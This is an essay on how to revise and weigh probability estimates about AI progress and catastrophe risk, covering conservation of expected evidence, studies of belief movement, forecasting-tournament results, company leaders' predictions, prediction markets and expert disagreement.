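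A lack of news about an event is evidence that it didn't happen only if people would have heard about it. Outsiders might never learn of a minor escape inside an AI company, for example. A year without a catastrophe may also include near misses, which should count too. If the attack on Hugging Face was three times as likely if AI agents are hard to control than if they aren't, it would take about 54 quiet periods, each lowering the odds that they are hard to control by 2%, to cancel out that evidence.

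## Revising by the right amount over time

Someone waiting for a rare event can usually predict which way their credence will move. In the Ukraine example, a person with even odds between a 2% risk of a nuclear attack and no risk should expect the next delivery of weapons to pass quietly and their credence in the risky theory to fall. It may seem that they should lower it now and save themselves the wait. But they also see a 1% chance of an attack (half of 2%), which would take their credence to 100%. In the other 99% of cases it would fall to about 49.5%. The average is exactly where they started:

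1% × 100% + 99% × 49.5% = 50%

The same holds for any claim and any evidence. Either the evidence appears or it doesn't, so the probability of the claim splits into two parts:

P(claim) = P(evidence) × P(claim if evidence) + P(no evidence) × P(claim if no evidence)

The two "if" terms are the credences the person will hold after looking, so today's credence has to equal the average of the later ones, weighted by how likely each is. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. If seeing something would raise a credence, then not seeing it must lower the credence at least slightly. The philosopher Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 whose position was inconsistent with this rule, because they would let evidence make them more worried about AI but would let only abstract argument make them less worried.

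### Alarm that people could have predicted

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, many people became much more worried about AI, including some who had expected AI to improve about that fast. Carlsmith thought this was a mistake and used GPT-6, then years away, to explain it. Suppose you are 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Then your credence today should be

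0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Instead of working this out, most people ask themselves how worried they feel. Nothing around them is frightening, so they say 10%. Others do consider the two cases, but they find it hard to fear a machine that is still far off, so they put the risk at only 20% even if the model is scary smart. Their overall estimate today is therefore 18%. When the model arrives and they use it, they jump to 50%, even though it is just what they expected.

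Carlsmith uses a bet to show why this is inconsistent. A ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe (and we pretend someone could collect). You agree now to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. Since you expect to put the risk at 20% in that case, you think you are selling a $20 ticket at a profit. But if GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, you will think the ticket is worth $50, and you will have to sell it for $30.

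He had made the mistake himself. His six-step estimate of 5% included a 65% chance that people would build the dangerous kind of AI by 2070. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, which is the risk if such AI is built. He was therefore predicting that he would look at machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion and feel 92% sure that things would be fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He more than doubled the estimate soon after publishing it.

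The rule applies only to later credences that you expect to be reasonable. A woman with a phobia of flying knows she will feel sure the plane is going to crash once it takes off, but she shouldn't raise her estimate of the danger today to match. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self about AI because that self will have seen more, and he says he would have to trust it equally if it turned out calmer. But if a new model does exactly what you predicted and still terrifies you, conservation of expected evidence shows only that one of your two credences is wrong, not whether you were too calm before or are panicking now.

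It helps to write down what you would believe under each outcome before you know which one will happen. Someone who wonders how much to worry about AI agents could write down in January what their credence would be if there were another attack like the one on Hugging Face by the end of the year, what it would be if there weren't, and how likely such an attack is. If the weighted average of the two credences differs from the one they have been giving, they can correct one of the numbers before any news arrives.

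### How far a credence can be expected to rise

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how often large changes of mind should happen. Call today's credence p, and let q be the chance that it will ever reach k times p. Imagine that you stop revising the first time it gets there. The average of the credences you could end up with must still be p. The cases in which you reach k × p contribute q × k × p to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero, so

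p ≥ q × k × p, and therefore q ≤ 1/k

A person should think it at most 50% likely that one of their credences will ever double, and at most 10% likely that it will ever grow tenfold. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is 1% likely should therefore be at least 90% sure that their credence will never reach 10%.

This condition is hard for confident sceptics to meet. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million, though he doubts that such estimates make much sense. Starting from that estimate, the chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2% is at most one in 10,000. Other sceptics put the risk below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the argument for catastrophe. If such a paper would raise their estimate to 2%, and they think there is a 10% chance of one appearing in the next decade, their estimate should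 already be at least 0.2%.

The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance, and there is at most a 1% chance that this estimate of survival will ever grow a hundredfold, to 1%. So they should be at least 99% sure that nothing they learn, from a breakthrough in safety research to a treaty that works, will ever lower their estimate of doom to 99%.

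Views in the middle leave much more room for large changes. In the 2023 project on extinction risk, the median sceptic, at 0.12%, should have thought there was at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. But a person at 20% thought there was an 80% chance that the century would end without a catastrophe, in which case their credence would fall to zero. Moving from 20% to 0.12% after reading a good argument would be a large change, but it would be consistent with having started at 20%.

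None of this is a reason to resist evidence just to look consistent. If you said 0.1% last year and now think 10% is right, either something unlikely happened or last year's number was badly thought out, and the second is far more common. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and using the better number. He also warns against applying the arithmetic to numbers made up on the spot. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. Under the limit, a rise that large had at most a one in ten billion chance, but the only problem is that the person never had a credence precise enough to test.

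### Why a credence can drift in one direction

Gregory Lewis, who has written about forecasting, argues that a rational credence need not be as likely to rise as to fall, though people often conclude that it must be. Conservation of expected evidence fixes only the average of your possible future credences. If a large chance of a small rise is balanced by a small chance of a large drop, you can predict that your credence will probably rise.

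Questions with a deadline are the simplest case. Your credence that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth before the year 3000 should fall slightly every year that none does, and rise sharply if astronomers find one on its way. Lewis shows that this pattern is more general. In January 2022, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of being re-elected as president of France. Suppose that good news for him would raise this to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. These average 60% only if good news is twice as likely as bad. That makes sense because he is the favourite, so the next poll will probably favour him too. A forecaster's next revision should usually be more likely to move away from 50% than towards it.

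A sceptic about AI risk might therefore expect to become less worried over time. Carlsmith gives an exception, which he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will tell you so. You will probably see no sign, and your credence that you will die will then rise to 10%, even though you will probably live.

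Someone who thinks that very advanced AI is likely but probably survivable is in the same position. Each year that AI keeps advancing makes the danger more likely to arise, so their worry should grow, but only a little, and then shrink if the danger passes. A passenger who goes from 8% to 50% when there is no sign has either noticed something else or never believed the 8%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, has written that a good reasoner's credences should wander unpredictably. He says such a person spends their life watching others move, slowly and predictably, to positions the good reasoner reached years earlier. Lewis is right that this is too strong if it means nobody should be able to predict in which direction a good reasoner's credences will move. But Yudkowsky's defenders reasonably reply that people who react sluggishly to evidence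 also drift in one direction. If steady drift is twice as likely from sluggish forecasters as from good ones, which is only a guess, then seeing it should raise your credence that a forecaster is sluggish from 50% to 67%. Settling whether they are sluggish requires scoring their forecasts on many questions, because a sluggish forecaster's 80% claims will come true more than 80% of the time.

People can also easily mistake overconfidence for being ahead of everyone else. Suppose a perfectly calibrated crowd gives ten events a 90% chance each, while one forecaster gives each of them 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd moves toward his view. He seems to have been ahead of the crowd, but his Brier score is worse, at 0.098 compared with 0.090, because he lost more on the single miss than he gained on the other nine questions.

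### Comparing movement with what was learned

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned conservation of expected evidence into a test. It can be applied to a record of someone's credences without knowing what the right credences would have been. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, which means that people should, on average, change their minds only as much as they are learning.

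The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence moves from p to q, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By conservation of expected evidence, the average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Suppose you toss a fair coin twice. Before the first toss, the probability of getting two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss lands tails, your credence drops to zero, a movement (squared change) of 1/16. If it lands heads, your credence rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

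We can use this to calculate how many small revisions a big question should take. A credence of 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, and a step of one percentage point has a movement of 0.0001, so reaching certainty in such steps takes 0.25 ÷ 0.0001, or 2,500 steps on average. From 20% it takes an average of 1,600, and from 1% it takes 99. Individual cases vary widely, and half of those who start at 1% reach zero on their first step. With steps of ten points, reaching certainty from 50% takes only 25 steps on average.

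Thomas Kwa applied this to AI in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. If evidence about whether humanity survives arrives evenly over ten years, someone at 50% should change their estimate by one percentage point four or five times a week. A critic described the opposite extreme, in which a catastrophe would come without warning. The estimate would then fall by about a tenth of a percentage point each week without a catastrophe and make at most one large jump. The two later agreed that some evidence will almost always arrive early, but that people shouldn't try to make a set number of small revisions, because scrutinizing individual news stories is a poor way to think about the question.

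The test is better at detecting people who move too much than people who move too little. Suppose a man's credence in an AI catastrophe is 10% after good news and 40% after bad news. He starts at 10%, where the uncertainty is 0.09. A single swing to 40% has a movement of 0.3², or 0.09, which is all the movement he should expect before the question is settled. After ten swings he has moved ten times that much, and by the same reasoning as the 1/k limit, a rational person has at most a 10% chance of doing so. He is probably giving each piece of news too much weight, or forgetting what he knew before it.

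A single record of tiny steps in one direction doesn't prove that someone updated wrongly, which supports Lewis. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances a little, so if he never makes one, the credence of an observer who updates correctly will climb to 100% in tiny steps.

When Augenblick and Rabin tested more than 3,000 forecasters on nearly 300 political events, they found that forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market moved by close to the justified amount. *How Much Can I Make* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that ordinary people's beliefs about their own wages moved more than five times as much as they should have.

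### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Psychologists have found that people sometimes react too little to evidence and sometimes too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, explain much of the conflict by how informative the evidence is. In the simplest part of their experiment, 500 people started with even odds between two possibilities and saw one clue. The clues came in 16 strengths, which should have moved a rational person to anywhere from just over 50% to near certainty. People overreacted when the right answer was below 60% and underreacted when it was above about 67%. They treated the weakest clues as twice as strong as they were.

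The switch came at about 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Measuring strength as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the researchers fitted the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Applied to evidence from earlier examples, the formula gives:

| Evidence | True likelihood ratio | How people would tend to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Four months without an AI catastrophe | 1.04 | 1.08 |
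| Evidence at the switching point | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | 3 | 2.6 |
| The neighbour's overflowing mailbox | 12 | 5.8 |

The small difference in the first row compounds. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.04 should multiply the odds by about 1.5. Someone who reads each one as 1.08 will multiply them by about 2.2.

The experiment's clues were much tidier than news, and its participants had little money at stake, but Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20,000 sporting events and in the prices of stock-market options. Long before the outcome, when a day's news is weak evidence about it, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In the last two weeks before an option expired, when each day's news matters more, they moved by about the right amount or too little. Some participants in the experiment could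 also buy clues, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

Somebody who follows AI every day is in a similar position. Most of what they read is weak evidence, such as a leaked benchmark score, an executive's boast or a chatbot's silly mistake, and they will tend to overreact to it. A few times a year something much more informative happens, and they will tend to react too little. Their credence can change a lot from week to week and still have moved far too little by the end of the year. Reading fewer stories and spending longer on the important ones should help with both problems.

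### Do small steps make people more accurate?

Forecasting tournaments show how accurate people revise their views outside the laboratory. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 political and economic questions from a four-year tournament. On average, the 515 people in the main sample, who worked alone, made two forecasts per question and changed their credence by 20 percentage points when they revised it. Superforecasters, analysed separately, averaged about five forecasts per question and 11 points per revision.

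The researchers measured each person's forecasting habits on one half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. People who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Re-entering the same forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

The data don't support advising people to make smaller revisions. People who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who revised often started out no better than others but improved as the deadline approached. The researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if their revisions had been larger or smaller. Shrinking the revisions by 30% made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% made scores 0.3% better. About 65% of people would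 have done better with larger revisions, and 25% with smaller ones.

The study's best evidence about causes comes from the training. The tournament's organisers randomly assigned about half of the participants to receive roughly an hour of instruction on finding base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. The training improved accuracy by 8 to 10%. Trained participants also made revisions that were 12% smaller, although nobody had told them to. They revised about 15% more often, but that difference could have been chance. Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the training caused the better accuracy and the smaller revisions.

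Atanasov and colleagues go further and estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the gain in accuracy, with a confidence interval from 9% to 55%. This estimate is less secure because nobody randomly assigned the size of forecasters' revisions. Learning to start from a base rate could have improved their first forecasts, and the smaller revisions could be a result of that improvement rather than a cause of the gain in accuracy.

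Two of the study's results seem to conflict. The recalculated forecasts suggest that people revised too little, but Augenblick and Rabin's test, applied to the same tournament, shows that they revised too much. Both could be true if people overreacted to weak news and underreacted to strong news, as in the experiment with clues.

The findings may apply less well to AI. Nearly three-quarters of the tournament's questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and it didn't. Small steps suit questions like that. On the remaining questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was weaker and could have been due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, where one decisive result can follow months without news. AI has had several such results this year. Someone who put the chance of AI solving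 a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 at 10%, and moved to 15% after the Navier–Stokes proof, would have taken a small step but ended up far too low, because Navier–Stokes is one of those problems.

### Did the LEAP panel move enough?

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panellists spread their probabilities over Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which electricity is at level 8. The answers of people who took part both times changed as follows:

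| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most people (74%) moved by no more than one level from their earlier answer. The rest moved further, 15% up and 11% down. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely rose from 7 to 8. Among experts it was 8 both times, but the share who chose it rose from 38% to 53%.

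To judge whether a change of 0.20 on a ten-level scale was too small for nine months of rapid AI progress, we need to know how much the experts should have expected to move. Augenblick and Rabin's test works for averages like these only if we also know the variance, which measures how widely a person spreads their probabilities. The expected squared change in the average then equals the expected fall in variance.

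We can roughly estimate how much a single expert's forecast should change in nine months. In spring, the experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and 30% to lower levels, which implies a variance of about 1.3. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, which would leave a variance of about 0.65 for a single expert. Nine months is a twentieth of the time until 2040, so if the evidence arrives evenly, it should remove a twentieth of that variance, or 0.033. The typical change is the square root of this, about 0.18 levels.

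By that standard, the experts' average moved by an ordinary amount and the superforecasters' by about twice as much. Individuals moved far more. Since 26% of them changed by more than a whole level, the average squared change was at least 0.26, eight times the expected 0.033. That would be reasonable only if the nine months had resolved about 40% of the panellists' uncertainty. More likely, many of them had no settled answer and gave a somewhat different one each time. Those random differences largely cancel out in the group average, so it is a better guide to how the panel responded to the evidence.

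Whether an ordinary step was enough depends on how surprising those nine months were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, showed that AI's benchmark results had outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations. Superforecasters in particular had underestimated AI before, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, so it makes sense that they moved further than the experts. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a different survey were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 points too low. People who had expected fast progress and then saw it had little reason to change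 their view of 2040.

AI's effect on society by 2040 also depends on laws, costs and how quickly organisations change, not only on what benchmarks measure. New evidence can change how confident a forecaster is without changing their average estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a group that regularly revises its forecasts of when AI will automate programming, reports that the group's dates became only slightly earlier, but that it feels more confident in them because its model and evidence have improved.

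So the experts may have moved somewhat too little, but the change of 0.20 is weak evidence of it. It would be more worrying if their average rose by a similar amount in every survey, always after results better than they had forecast. The panel gave its answers in April and May, before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. A panellist who moved by 0.2 levels in response to the previous nine months should probably move further in response to these two events. People tend to underrate strong evidence in particular, so the next time the institute asks this question will be a better test of whether the panel reacts too slowly.

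## Choosing whom to rely on

Most people will never follow AI as closely as LEAP's panellists do, so they have to defer, which means adopting another person's or group's credence because of who holds it, without checking the reasons for it. Deferring is reasonable if they have some way to tell good advisers from bad ones.

Credentials alone are a weak guide. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions and checking which came true. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the experts barely beat "dart-throwing chimps". A record of accurate forecasts on similar questions is a better reason to trust someone. AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders, prediction markets and AI forecasting systems all have records, but on different kinds of questions, and some of them profit when people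 believe their forecasts.

### Experts and superforecasters

The most direct comparison of experts with superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried, mostly without success, to change each other's minds about the largest risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

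Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
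| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two fields had different experts, but perhaps people tend to enter a field because they expect a lot from it.

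Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that take no skill: predict no change, or predict that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

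Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats five in six of the others. There was weak evidence that medians were more accurate than predicting no change, but none that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend. A reader choosing between a panel's median and the forecast of its most impressive member should usually take the median, then compare it with the trend.

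The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any of the risks up to 2100. The short-run record is therefore little help in judging the danger from AI, whether people cite superforecasters' low estimates to dismiss it or the experts' better AI forecasts as proof that it is high. Few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so a link may still appear as more questions are settled. One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%.

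AI researchers seem to learn from their errors. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both badly underestimated benchmark scores at first. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The learning has been incomplete, though. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on LEAP predicted that AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although it did so by solving only five of 15 problems.

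### Were company leaders only slightly too optimistic?

Todd compared groups of forecasters over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but "only a little". Todd says that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. *AI 2027* also did well in his comparison, since events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in its scenario.

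The best-known prediction to test this on is one Dario Amodei made in March 2025. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. The six months ended in September 2025, and Amodei later called the prediction "absolutely true" before limiting it to "many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that it hadn't come true even inside his own company, unless one counts code in a way most people wouldn't.

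By January 2026, Amodei's prediction was closer to coming true. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had submitted 49 pull requests in two days, all written entirely by Claude. An OpenAI researcher also said that he no longer wrote any code. Both work for companies that make these tools, so their experience shows what was possible rather than typical. Daring Fireball had saved the prediction for a year to mock it, but then found it more oversimplified than wrong.

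Other predictions did worse. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. In January 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both as missed, along with Amodei's. By August it had graded five predictions, and only one, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, had come true. But the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be more extreme than most, so its 20% success rate doesn't fairly estimate how often leaders are right. Altman's "may" also makes it hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

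Todd's rule allows a prediction to take three times as long as promised. That is a small error for a six-month prediction, but Musk's deadline was 21 months away. Three times that runs to the middle of 2029, so the rule would still allow a prediction that has plainly failed. Company leaders also disagree. The day after Amodei spoke, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI might write 20 to 30% of code, "not 90%" (Fortune, 2025). Todd's finding holds up reasonably well for leading developers' claims about what their systems will soon do, but much less well for claims about surpassing all humans or transforming other companies. Readers can soon test it again, because in January 2026 Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish.

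The leaders of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, because they see models before release. They also have reasons to exaggerate. A forecast of rapid progress helps them raise money, hire researchers and sign up customers before their competitors do, and they rarely face consequences if the progress comes a year later than they predicted. Krishna's incentives are different, since IBM earns a lot from consultants whose work such AI might replace. Incentives like these reduce the likelihood ratio of a leader's forecast, though they don't make it false. Suppose a chief executive would announce that a breakthrough is a year away 90% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it weren't. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which should move someone from 50% to 60%. A forecast counts for more when it hurts the forecaster's business, for example when a company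 tells investors that its next model will be late.

### When a good record doesn't carry over

Todd's 18 months were a period of rapid acceleration, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would have looked skilled, just as someone who always predicts rising house prices looks skilled during a boom. Suppose half of commentators always predict fast progress, and the other half are skilled forecasters who, on the evidence of early 2025, had an even chance of predicting it. Two-thirds of the commentators who predicted fast progress would then be people who always do. Checking ten of each commentator's forecasts instead of one would help less than it seems, because forecasts of AI progress tend to be right or wrong together.

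Scores from quiet periods favor forecasters who always predict that nothing will happen. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every year will have a better score than one who correctly said 2%. Sempere, himself a member of a group of successful forecasters, suspects that short-term questions teach people to expect slow change, and that this habit may mislead them about the long run.

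It helps to look for correct forecasts that a permanent optimist or pessimist would have got wrong. Todd expected AI's abilities to improve fast but have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and was right about both. The second forecast is better evidence of skill than another correct forecast of a high benchmark score.

Track records are also less informative for longer-range forecasts. Tetlock found in his early work that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. Sempere cites a later study in which experts predicting slow-moving political developments over 25 years had a Brier score of 0.07. That is close to a perfect score of 0, but if 93% of such developments go the way everyone expects, a forecaster can score about that well by assigning the base rate to every question.

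### What prediction markets can and can't price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. If a contract sells for 30 cents, traders are treating the event as about 30% likely. Traders who exaggerate lose money, so markets are a useful check on company leaders' claims. In Tetlock's 2011–2015 forecasting tournament, markets beat teams of ordinary forecasters by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

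*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* credits the win over intelligence analysts to the project's best method of combining forecasts, and calls the popular summary of these results, that superforecasters beat the analysts by 30%, a misconception. The review found surprisingly few studies that compare forecasters with experts, and in the best one the two groups performed about equally well.

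Markets work best on questions that are settled soon. Traders who buy a contract for 2040 give up 14 years of interest. At 4% a year, a dollar in 2040 is worth 58 cents today, so even a contract on a certain event might trade at 58 cents unless the market pays interest on traders' money. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so its price is almost no guide to the risk. Sempere describes the same problem with bets on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. Traders do best to bet against it, because the winnings from betting on it would be worth little in a world where everyone is rich.

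The exact wording of a contract also matters. Alexander's main complaint about markets in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* is that traders exploit resolution criteria that don't match what people think the question means.

### When equally good judges disagree

Suppose two advisers have similar records and incentives but give very different answers. Philosophers have argued about a simpler case, in which you are one of the two. They call someone your epistemic peer if they have the same evidence as you and are equally good at judging it.

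David Christensen gave this example in 2007. You and a friend split a restaurant bill in your heads. Both of you are usually right, but this time you get $43 each and your friend gets $45. Christensen says you should now be about equally confident in the two answers. Adam Elga defended a general rule of this kind, the equal weight view. Suppose you always favoured your own answer. After a hundred such dinners, you would conclude that you had been right more often than your friend, and so must be better at arithmetic, without ever having checked a bill. Elga argues that this would be absurd, so you shouldn't favour your own answer.

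Thomas Kelly has defended a more steadfast view. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, which is what you hold, but your peer has misjudged it and holds 80%. Under equal weight, you should both move to 50%. Kelly objects that this treats good and bad reasoning as equally good and replaces the evidence with two people's opinions about it. In his later work he accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but insists that the original evidence still counts. Christensen's side can reply that the person who misjudged the evidence feels just as sure of their judgment. Kelly is right that the evidence hasn't changed, but you can't use that fact to decide who should move if you can't tell which of you made the mistake.

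A practical response to disagreement is to look for a check that doesn't depend on either person's answer. If your friend says you each owe $450, more than the whole bill, you can be fairly sure your friend made the mistake. It also matters whether the other person is a peer. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither has much reason to think the other a good judge of such matters. People who disagree about AI catastrophe are often in the same position. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides one independent check. Its worried and unworried participants were about equally accurate, which gives each side a reason to move at least some way towards the other.

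Giving two sides equal weight can produce estimates that differ by a factor of six, depending on how one averages. In the institute's 2023 project, the median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. The ordinary average is about 10%. Another method is to convert the estimates to odds, roughly 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, and take the square root of their product, which gives 1 to 58, or 1.7%. The ordinary average makes sense if one side is simply right and you don't know which. The second method treats the difference between 1% and 0.1% as about as large as the difference between 1% and 10%.

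Gregory Lewis goes further in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, arguing that people should treat their own view as one among many and adopt roughly what the relevant experts believe. To keep their own thinking from being lost, he suggests holding two credences, one "by my lights" and one that takes everybody's opinion into account. A programmer might say of a forecast about AI, "From what I see at work I'd put it at 60%, but given what others think I'd bet at 30%." The first number is useful to other people because it gives them information they don't already have, and the second is the one to act on.

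Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017, argues for sometimes trusting your own judgement. He believed that the Bank of Japan was costing its country a fortune by creating too little money, although its officials knew far more about central banking than he did. The officials didn't lose their own money if they were wrong, and nobody who spotted the mistake could profit by correcting it. Yudkowsky contrasts this with share prices, where anyone who notices an error can make money from it, which also corrects the price. He therefore asks whether somebody who could fix the mistake would have gained by doing so.

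Defenders of modesty reply that cranks can give the same explanation for why the experts have failed, and that most people who think they have found an expert mistake are wrong. That is a good reason to expect to lose most such disputes. But Yudkowsky's question still helps in deciding how much to defer. Investors lose large sums if they misjudge an AI company's revenue, so an amateur shouldn't expect to forecast it better than they do. Nobody gets rich by correcting an estimate of extinction risk that is too low or too high, so the expert consensus on that deserves less deference. This doesn't justify Yudkowsky's own confidence that AI will kill everyone, because the lack of a reliable consensus isn't evidence for any particular alternative. Even in the Japanese case, he sided with some economists against others, which is a much smaller step than rejecting all of them.

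### Why ten opinions may count as one

Both equal weight and modesty require counting opinions, and opinions are easy to count twice. Suppose Omar judges claims of a certain kind correctly 70% of the time, and you begin with even odds. If he says that a claim is true, you should be 70% sure of it. If nine equally reliable people work it out separately and agree with him, each agreement multiplies the odds by another 7/3, and you should be more than 99.9% sure.

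Now suppose the nine just believed Omar. Their agreement then adds nothing, as with the news stories that repeated METR's estimate, and your confidence should stay at 70%. But most people who repeat a claim check it a little. Suppose each of the nine would have refused to repeat it 1% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false. Their agreement would then raise your confidence from 70% to 77%. Agreement from one other person who had worked it out independently would have raised it to 84%.

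The same thing happens with numerical estimates. If n people's errors have a correlation of r with each other, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical, their average is about as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between errors | Ten people count as | A thousand people count as |
|---|---|---|
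| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

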